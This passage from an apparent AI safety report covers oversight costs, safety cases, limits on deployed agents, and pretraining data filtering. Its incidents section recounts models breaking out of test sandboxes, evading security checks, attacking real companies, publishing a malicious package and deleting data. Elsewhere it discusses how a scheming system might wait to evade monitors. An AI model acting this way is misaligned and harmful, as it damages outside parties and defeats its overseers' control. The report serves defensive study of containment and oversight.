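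In the invented example, an unreviewed task has an expected harm of $25 once the agent is off the network, and reviewing it costs $30. If mistakes don't build on each other, the formula gives a review rate of zero, which agrees with the table. With β at 1.5, it gives a rate of about 93%. Whether mistakes build on each other can therefore matter more than a modest change in the price of review.

The formula treats every reviewed action as harmless, but reviewers miss some harmful ones, especially when they are tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue and finds that sending a reviewer more actions improves safety up to a point, after which fatigue outweighs the extra checking. In its model, a safeguard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day is less safe than one that sends five. Reviewers also disagreed about which actions were risky. On 125 actions that people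 labelled by hand, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The fatigue result comes from a model rather than from observing reviewers at work, so it is better evidence that too much review can reduce safety than of where the limit lies.

### Where averages mislead

A 0.4% chance of losing $5 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $20,000. But a company with $1 million in the bank would survive losing $20,000 and would not survive losing $5 million. It might sensibly choose both safeguards in the example, giving up $6,000 of expected gain to reduce its chance of ruin from 0.4% to 0.04%.

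The same reasoning applies more strongly to deaths, which no amount of useful work can reverse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses among severe harms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators set lower maximum probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation authorities do.

One way to follow this advice is to fix a limit on risk first and then look for the safeguards that meet it with the least work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does this in a mathematical model of a person overseeing an AI agent. It considers only arrangements in which the agent never carries out an unsafe action, and picks the one that needs the least oversight. It proves that neither party can reduce the oversight further by changing its own behaviour without making the arrangement unsafe. But the proof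 assumes that the person and the agent share a goal, so it doesn't cover a misaligned system. Real operators also rarely have a risk-free option and have to accept a very small risk.

Safeguards can fail together, which makes it hard to show that a risk is small. The 0.04% in the example is correct only if reviewers catch harmful actions that don't need a network as often as they catch the rest. If reviewers miss all the actions that don't need a network, the chance of disaster stays at 0.4%. The company has then spent $24,000 on review without lowering the risk, and its net gain is $36,000. Automated monitors can fail together too. As Clymer and colleagues point out, models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, though developers can train them on different data and measure how often their errors coincide.

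A misaligned system may also wait to act until it is less likely to be caught. Suppose a reviewer catches every harmful action on nine days out of ten, but none on the tenth. The reviewer will catch 90% of harmful actions that occur at random, but none from a system that can recognise the tenth day and wait for it. Against such a system, the reviewer's performance on the worst day matters more than the average. The average can also mislead when reviewers approve actions one at a time because, as OpenAI has observed, steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

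A clean record is weaker evidence for the same reason. An agent that caused harm at random on 1 task in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an incident, so a clean record of that length would suggest a lower rate. But an agent waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would have the same record.

Control researchers therefore test safeguards against a system that is trying its best to defeat them. Clymer and colleagues show how to turn the results into a probability. Suppose a test copy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, gets caught in 38%, and fails unnoticed in the rest. If the company would shut all its systems down after catching one attempt, the chance that a success comes first is

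2% / (2% + 38%) = 5%.

This assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. But a system might learn about the safeguards from an unnoticed attempt, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the copy practise before measuring its success.

### Four arguments that a system is safe

A safety case combines such evidence to support a decision about a particular use. Several British industries already used safety cases when Clymer and colleagues proposed a version for AI. In their version, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. If the company in the invented example had to meet that threshold for its $5 million loss, cutting network access would not be enough, but using both safeguards would be if the company could show that they don't fail together.

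The developer first describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then argues that no part of the system is likely to cause those outcomes, alone or together with other parts. Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

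An AI system is safe through **inability** if it could not do the harm even without restrictions, just as an infant could not commit a robbery. To test this, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could use the system to cause a disaster. The team then designs harmless tasks that require the same abilities and trains the system to perform them. If the system still fails by a wide margin, it probably lacks those abilities.

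Clymer and colleagues thought this argument was strong and that developers could already make it, but they expected it to stop working as systems improved. A system that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. OpenAI's concern about Astra in 2026 suggests that the argument was already starting to fail for hacking.

Unlearning fits most naturally here, because a model that has lost dangerous knowledge lacks it wherever it runs. Clymer and colleagues list it under control instead, because the developer removes the knowledge and has to keep checking, with a relearning test, that it has not returned. They rate unlearning as weak to moderate evidence on its own. A system could do harm without special knowledge, for instance by persuading someone to help it, and a developer might not be able to remove its ability to persuade without damaging its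 general reasoning.

**Control.** A control argument, in the narrow sense, claims that the safeguards would stop the system from doing the harm, even if it might be able to do it without them. The tests are much the same as for inability, except that the safeguards are in place and the red team looks for ways around them. This argument can cover more capable systems than inability can. It is weaker when the system might find a plan that the red team would never think of, although the red team has the advantages of knowing the safeguards and getting repeated tries. It also depends on keeping the model's weights secure.

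In a **trustworthiness** argument, the developer claims that the system could do the harm but won't, because it is aligned. Good behaviour in tests is necessary but not sufficient to show this, because a rare input might cause a failure that no test revealed, or the system might be behaving well only until the tests are over. Clymer and colleagues thought that making this argument convincingly for advanced systems would probably require fundamental research advances.

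**Deference.** People might accept an AI adviser's judgement about a system too complex for them to assess, just as they might accept the word of the head of the security company that the diamond is safe. The adviser would have to be honest and judge at least as well as the human experts, so the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for it. Even an honest adviser can be mistaken, so Wentworth's worry about research that looks good but is wrong applies here too.

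Most safety cases would combine these arguments. For example, a control argument for an agent may depend on a second model that monitors it, and the developer then has to explain why the monitor is trustworthy.

The people who write a safety case may also leave out dangers, and its readers may not notice. After a British military aircraft crashed, an investigator proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on how things could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend both, with independent experts writing the risk case and an evaluator weighing it against the developer's argument.

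### OpenAI's steps towards safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that the company is still building towards. OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings its own complexities.

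OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of safeguards whose balance changes as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. The model must pass a safety review before each move. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

The argument for safety changes with the safeguards. OpenAI does not yet consider alignment reliable enough to prevent harm by itself during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, which support a control argument. Once employees use a model for real work, isolation would prevent too much of that work, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and filters. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, part of the case shifts from control to trustworthiness, the kind of argument they thought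 needed the most research. At the same time, the model gains access to more systems and people, so a mistake about its aims could do more damage.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* already contained some elements of a safety case. It requires a written justification for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. OpenAI also says in the framework that it has treated models as having reached a dangerous level of ability when it could not rule this out.

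OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes plans for four outside organisations that study or test AI systems (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This resembles the independent risk case. The important difference is that Clymer and colleagues wanted an evaluator such as a regulator to be able to weigh both sides, while OpenAI's reviews are internal and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

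## Limiting what a deployed system can do

Suppose a doctor at a clinic falls ill, and the receptionist asks an AI agent to move Thursday's 40 appointments to other days and text the patients. The agent needs to read and change the doctor's calendar and send 40 messages. It doesn't need the patients' medical notes, the clinic's bank account or most of the internet, so the clinic can block the agent's access to all of these. The clinic can also have a person approve the steps that are hard to undo, and make sure someone can stop the agent partway through.

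*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report on agents that covers all these limits. The report sets out ten principles for managing agents and compares what developers and cloud companies have published about their practices with official guidance from China, the European Union, Singapore and the United States.

### Permissions

Under least privilege, a clinic's AI agent can edit one doctor's calendar and text the patients booked for Thursday, but it cannot open the medical notes, even if a patient texts back telling it to.

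Security staff traditionally set an employee's permissions once and review them from time to time. This works less well for an agent that handles appointments in the morning and bills in the afternoon, because the agent would have permission to do both all day. The companion report therefore proposes limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond it. Operators can also withhold some permissions entirely. For example, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents never run with administrator privileges.

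Limiting an agent's access requires someone to work out in advance what each task needs. If an agent that books appointments can't read medical notes, and only the notes mention that a patient needs an interpreter, it will book the appointment without one. Operators can avoid such problems by granting access to everything, but that removes the protection. Huawei Cloud warns users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against granting permissions with a single click to save time. Without isolation, OpenClaw runs with its user's permissions, and an attacker who takes it over gains full control of the computer.

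Least privilege also does not ensure that the agent uses its permissions well. The clinic's agent could still text all 40 patients the wrong date.

### Isolation and network access

An isolated environment, or sandbox, separates the agent from the rest of the computer. It is often a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer with its own files and memory. If the clinic's agent writes a program to sort the appointments, and the program deletes every file it can find, the clinic loses only the copies inside the virtual machine. Isolation limits the damage when a permission turns out to be too broad or someone hijacks the agent.

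Isolation can also make the agent less useful. Tencent Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory afterwards. This helps stop a harmful instruction from carrying over into the next session, but a clinic's agent would also forget that a particular patient can only come in the mornings. Staff have to connect the isolated environment to every outside service the task requires, and each connection gives the agent a possible way out.

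Restricting network access reduces the number of these connections. The clinic might allow only the calendar and text-message services. The agent then can't send the patient list to a stranger or read a web page that contains hidden instructions. It also can't check whether the new date is a public holiday. An operator can supply a stored copy of useful web pages, but the copy goes out of date. Restricting access limits a research agent more, because searching the web may be most of its job.

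### Traceable identity

An agent without its own identity logs in to the calendar as the receptionist, so all its changes appear under the receptionist's name. The companion report recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, along with credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and cannot be passed on. The calendar then records that the agent moved an appointment on the receptionist's behalf, and the clinic can trace a mistake to the agent and withdraw its access without locking the receptionist out.

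An identity blocks very little by itself, since an agent with valid credentials can still do whatever its permissions allow. Identities also take some work to administer, because one agent may create dozens of temporary helpers that exist for only a few minutes, and each needs credentials. Organisations also have to decide what happens when an agent is still working after the person who authorised it has logged off. The records need protection too, because the clinic's would contain patients' names and appointments.

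### Human approval

Guidance from Singapore's government lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user specifies. A clinic that uses an agent to reschedule appointments can undo a change to the calendar but can't take back a text message to a patient. The agent could therefore prepare the new schedule by itself, then ask the receptionist to approve it and the messages before sending them. This would delay the messages whenever the receptionist is away.

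The receptionist is likely to read one request covering the whole batch more carefully than 40 separate ones. The companion report finds that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain", partly because reviewers tire. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for approval only before actions with real-world consequences. It also required users to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents suggest that experienced users more often let an agent act without asking, but also interrupt it more often.

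Approval also depends on what the reviewer sees, because a misaligned agent that writes the summary could leave out the part the receptionist would object to. The operator of an untrusted model should therefore show reviewers the actual messages and calendar changes rather than the agent's description of them.

The companion report describes graduated autonomy, in which operators reduce the burden by relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is riskier if the agent may be misaligned, because a clean record is then weaker evidence of reliability.

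### The power to halt

Suppose the receptionist approves the plan and then notices, after 12 texts have gone out, that the new dates are in the wrong month. Halting the agent stops the other 28 texts, but it doesn't recall the first 12 or restore the calendar. The companion report therefore defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. Google Cloud suggests grouping related actions so an operator can undo them together. That would restore the clinic's calendar, but the 12 patients would still need a correction.

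The halt has to work from outside the agent, because if the clinic can only type "stop" into the chat window, it is relying on the agent to obey. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and China's AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" in highly autonomous systems.

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause problems, for example by leaving half the patients on an old schedule and half on a new one. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends that the operator first slow the agent's use of tools, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases.

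### Which practices are mature

The companion report finds the strongest agreement on measures that developers build in at the design stage. Least privilege is one of the clearest points of consensus, although it is not yet an enforceable rule. Developers can apply it with tools from ordinary computer security, which already work across different products. Agent identity is becoming a standard service on cloud platforms.

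Other practices are less settled. Governments and developers agree that people must be able to stop an agent, but the methods are still developing. Human oversight is also changing, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. Practices are least mature for groups of agents that work together and for the outside tools and services agents depend on. For example, if the clinic's agent passes the texting to another company's agent, no single party can see or stop the whole process.

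This is a judgement about agreement and adoption. The companion report maps what developers have published and what governments recommend, but it doesn't measure how much harm the practices prevent, and it describes its findings as exploratory. Its controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and it explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing misaligned goals. A practice can therefore be mature in the report's sense even if no one has shown that it would work against a capable misaligned system.

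### The incidents of 2026

Most of the incidents developers disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, training or internal use, often with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They are still relevant to deployed agents because those agents depend on many of the same limits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, OpenAI gave it a public benchmark on training small language models and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed those instead, and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given up.

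OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The harm was small but irreversible. In another case, the model evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it told the user what it was doing as it did so.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added monitoring that could pause a session. It then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model entered its user's other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. The user's permissions seem to have limited what the model could reach, which is the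 purpose of least privilege.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more serious incident, also in July, in which models in an internal hacking test got past the controls isolating them. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, and agents that were supposed to be separate had been able to exchange messages. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after an internal service became unstable and stopped. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

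Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were taking hacking tests in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and they had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing about 141,000 test records.

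In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The consequences varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
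- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the three July cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later concluded that it had given those statements too much weight. The models had ignored or misread strong evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They had also been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task, which it calls recklessness. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision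 to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

Opus 4.7 responded better to a change in its instructions. It knew that the company was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. None of the original instructions had specified which systems the models could attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was then its standard practice for hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This access is no longer standard at AISI.

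Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, which became public on 9 October. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

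One of Meta's models also reached a real organisation's systems during an evaluation, eWeek reports. According to *The Indian Express*, Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

### Pauses and stronger containment

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. It was also concerned about Astra's hacking ability.

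During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation around code written by models and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay active when no task requires them. It also redesigned the network controls so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot while working on a search task, despite limits on its access. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers.

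On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have live internet access during training. They now use a stored version of the web, as Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The exercise is meant to find such weaknesses, but the results suggest that ordinary security reviews had missed some.

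*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even on programs that have no stop function of their own. The most advanced research models also stop if the Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the remaining delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

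The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In the September incident, most of the delay came between detection and the decision to stop, which a faster switch would not have shortened. The more relevant change is that OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff when it detects that a model has reached the internet, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

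Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). After finding the cases it disclosed in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

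Courts may ultimately decide whether companies must use these measures. In November, California sued OpenAI, seeking a court order for safeguards. The state alleges that the company's agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

### What the incidents say about limits

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models make a strong case for limits that work whatever a model's aims are. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Its researchers needed weeks to work out why the models behaved this way and changed their explanation along the way, but a working network block would have prevented the damage under either explanation.

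Better training helped, but it would have been a weaker safeguard on its own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

In OpenAI's incidents, models that were supposed to be isolated got out. A sandbox that held for an older model may not hold for a newer one, since OpenAI's long-running model persisted where earlier ones had given up. This is a reason to use several limits that fail in different ways and to test them again with each new model. Monitoring is imperfect too, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

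These incidents don't show that the models were planning to subvert their developers. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI's long-running model was trying to finish its work, and it openly described at least one of its workarounds. A scheming model would have reason to hide its actions and wait for a better opportunity, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often models scheme or how well the limits would hold against a model that does.

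The incidents weaken the premise that the first very useful systems will be easy to contain, because a model that can get out of isolation to submit a benchmark result could presumably do the same for a worse purpose. They give little support to the fear that those systems already want to escape.

It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. After its first search missed a set of tests that had internet access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe as the four. But only 9.2 million of those records showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and in most of the others the model probably had no chance to do harm outside. When the British testers deliberately provided internet access, with the usual safeguards off, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. That figure comes from one model and one kind of test, and the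 rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

Cutting off the live internet is the most effective response to these incidents, but also the hardest to apply to deployed systems. OpenAI's employees use new models with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The clinic can restrict access more easily because its agent needs only two outside services. An agent that books travel or researches a market has to visit websites that nobody has checked in advance, so its operator has to rely more on narrow permissions, approval and the ability to stop the agent quickly.

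## Shaping what a model learns during training

Gaps in a model's knowledge stay with the model wherever it runs, unlike permissions and network blocks. Developers can shape what a model learns during pretraining by filtering the training data or by storing chosen knowledge in a part of the network that they can switch off later.

### How data filtering works

The developer first decides what the model should not learn. "Biology that could help someone make a weapon" is too vague for a program to apply, so the definition usually consists of written rules, examples or both. Researchers use the term "forget set" for the material the model should lose and "retain set" for the material on which its performance should not drop. Dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, is the hardest to sort. For example, a paper on how a virus enters cells could reasonably go in either set.

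Next, the developer trains a classifier on the examples. This is a smaller program that scores how likely a document is to be unwanted, usually from 0 to 1. It has to use little computing power per document, because the training data may contain hundreds of millions of them. The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

The developer trains the model from scratch on the remaining data, often adding other documents to replace those removed. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model in the same way on unfiltered data and compare the two on both sets. They may also run a relearning test by briefly retraining the filtered model on some of the removed material to see whether it regains the rest. A developer who discovers after training that the definition was wrong must either repeat the whole training run or try to remove the knowledge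 from the finished model.

A filter can miss unwanted documents, and it can remove useful ones. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and precision is the share of the documents it removes that really were unwanted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a list of technical terms from dangerous biology that had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. On those figures, if a collection contained 1,000 unwanted documents, the list would catch 980 of them, miss 20, and also remove about 1,250 harmless documents. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in a single score:

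F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The word list has an F1 score of 0.61, where a perfect filter would score 1. But F1 treats losing a useful document and missing a dangerous one as equally bad, and a developer worried about weapons may prefer to lose many useful documents rather than miss a few dangerous ones.

Several large developers have said that they filter training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or what effect this had. Some filters are also fairly general. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers removed personal data and explicit content but left detection tailored to specific harms for future work.

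### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Instead of real instructions for making weapons, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that is somewhat relevant to biological threats but harmless in itself. The forget set was 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

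A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The "strong" filter removed all the others. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage, which contained more scientific text, it passed documents with two or more terms to a classifier that could decide to keep them. In that stage, the weak filter removed 5% of the documents and the strong filter removed 9%. Every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

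The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so even a slight resemblance to the forget set was enough for a document to be removed. When they used the classifier throughout and raised the threshold to 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the main training documents, whereas the word list alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier was accurate, about eight in nine of the documents the word list removed were harmless.

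| Filter | Biology test, multiple choice | Biology test, answers scored separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests, but always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so models can beat chance without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never showed the choices side by side, and both filtered models scored close to chance on it.

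The filter removed a lot of harmless text, but general ability hardly changed. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, which led the work, concludes that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

In the relearning test, the researchers retrained the models on the 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested one for comparison, and it stopped working even after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain little of the filtered-out material.

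Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in the original training, and the retraining took less than a day on two chips. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would presumably be harder to obtain. It is unknown how much a model would learn from a smaller or worse collection. EleutherAI hopes the resistance is enough to stop people who have little data, but does not expect it to hold against unlimited retraining on good material.

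Filtering gave little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and retraining.

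A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find much of what it never learned, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That is somewhat reassuring about misuse, but less so about a misaligned agent, which could look up the information itself.

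The researchers had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors. Training on these false papers did not help, and often raised the biology score instead of lowering it, perhaps because a model can still learn a field's vocabulary from them.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for facts because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request.

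### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic has tried filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, did best with an F1 of 0.96, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

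At a threshold of 0.939, the filtered model answered 30.8% of the weapons-related questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, prose or code.

In Chen and colleagues' study, filtering left two thirds of the measured knowledge in place, a much weaker result than O'Brien and colleagues obtained. The high threshold may be part of the reason. The unfiltered model also scored only a little above chance, so the test could not have shown a large effect. Chen and colleagues did not run a relearning test.

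In one failed attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecked the smaller classifier's choices, and filtering slightly increased the weapons score. Claude had done best on the artificial documents, but real web pages look different, so a high F1 on a convenient test set does not guarantee a good filter.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article about water-saving agriculture contains one sentence on food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

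In the milder version of the method, the model still received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, the researchers also replaced those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

Few datasets have a label on every token, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels. They used a tool that splits a larger model's internal activity into thousands of features, chose 600 features with medical descriptions, and marked the tokens that strongly activated them. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the larger model on the full training data would have taken too much compute. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to an infection or to malicious software.

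The researchers compared the two approaches on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both approaches did the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology.

Their most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", calculated from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Loss falls predictably as developers spend more computing power on training, so a filtered model's loss on medical text can be used to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach it. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

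Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that the model knew one seven-thousandth as much medicine. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 17% higher. The 7,000 figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it probably relies on extending the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. They describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four orders of magnitude.

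Other tests support the general result. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. When asked open-ended health questions, the models with token filtering gave mostly wrong answers, one of which described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The advantage was much smaller in the relearning test. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading method of unlearning. It took three times as many after the milder form of token filtering, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger gap between document filtering and safeguards added after training. They used a different filter, safeguard and subject, so the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on such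 details.

A model without medical knowledge may still have to recognise a medical question to decline it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed from its data refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes medical questions easy to recognise because the model only has to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it was not.

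When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by catching more of the medical text, but it also removes more non-medical text.

### Storing knowledge in a removable part

The whole network learns from any unwanted data that a filter misses. Another approach is to train on all the data, but direct the unwanted knowledge into a small group of weights and delete those weights after training.

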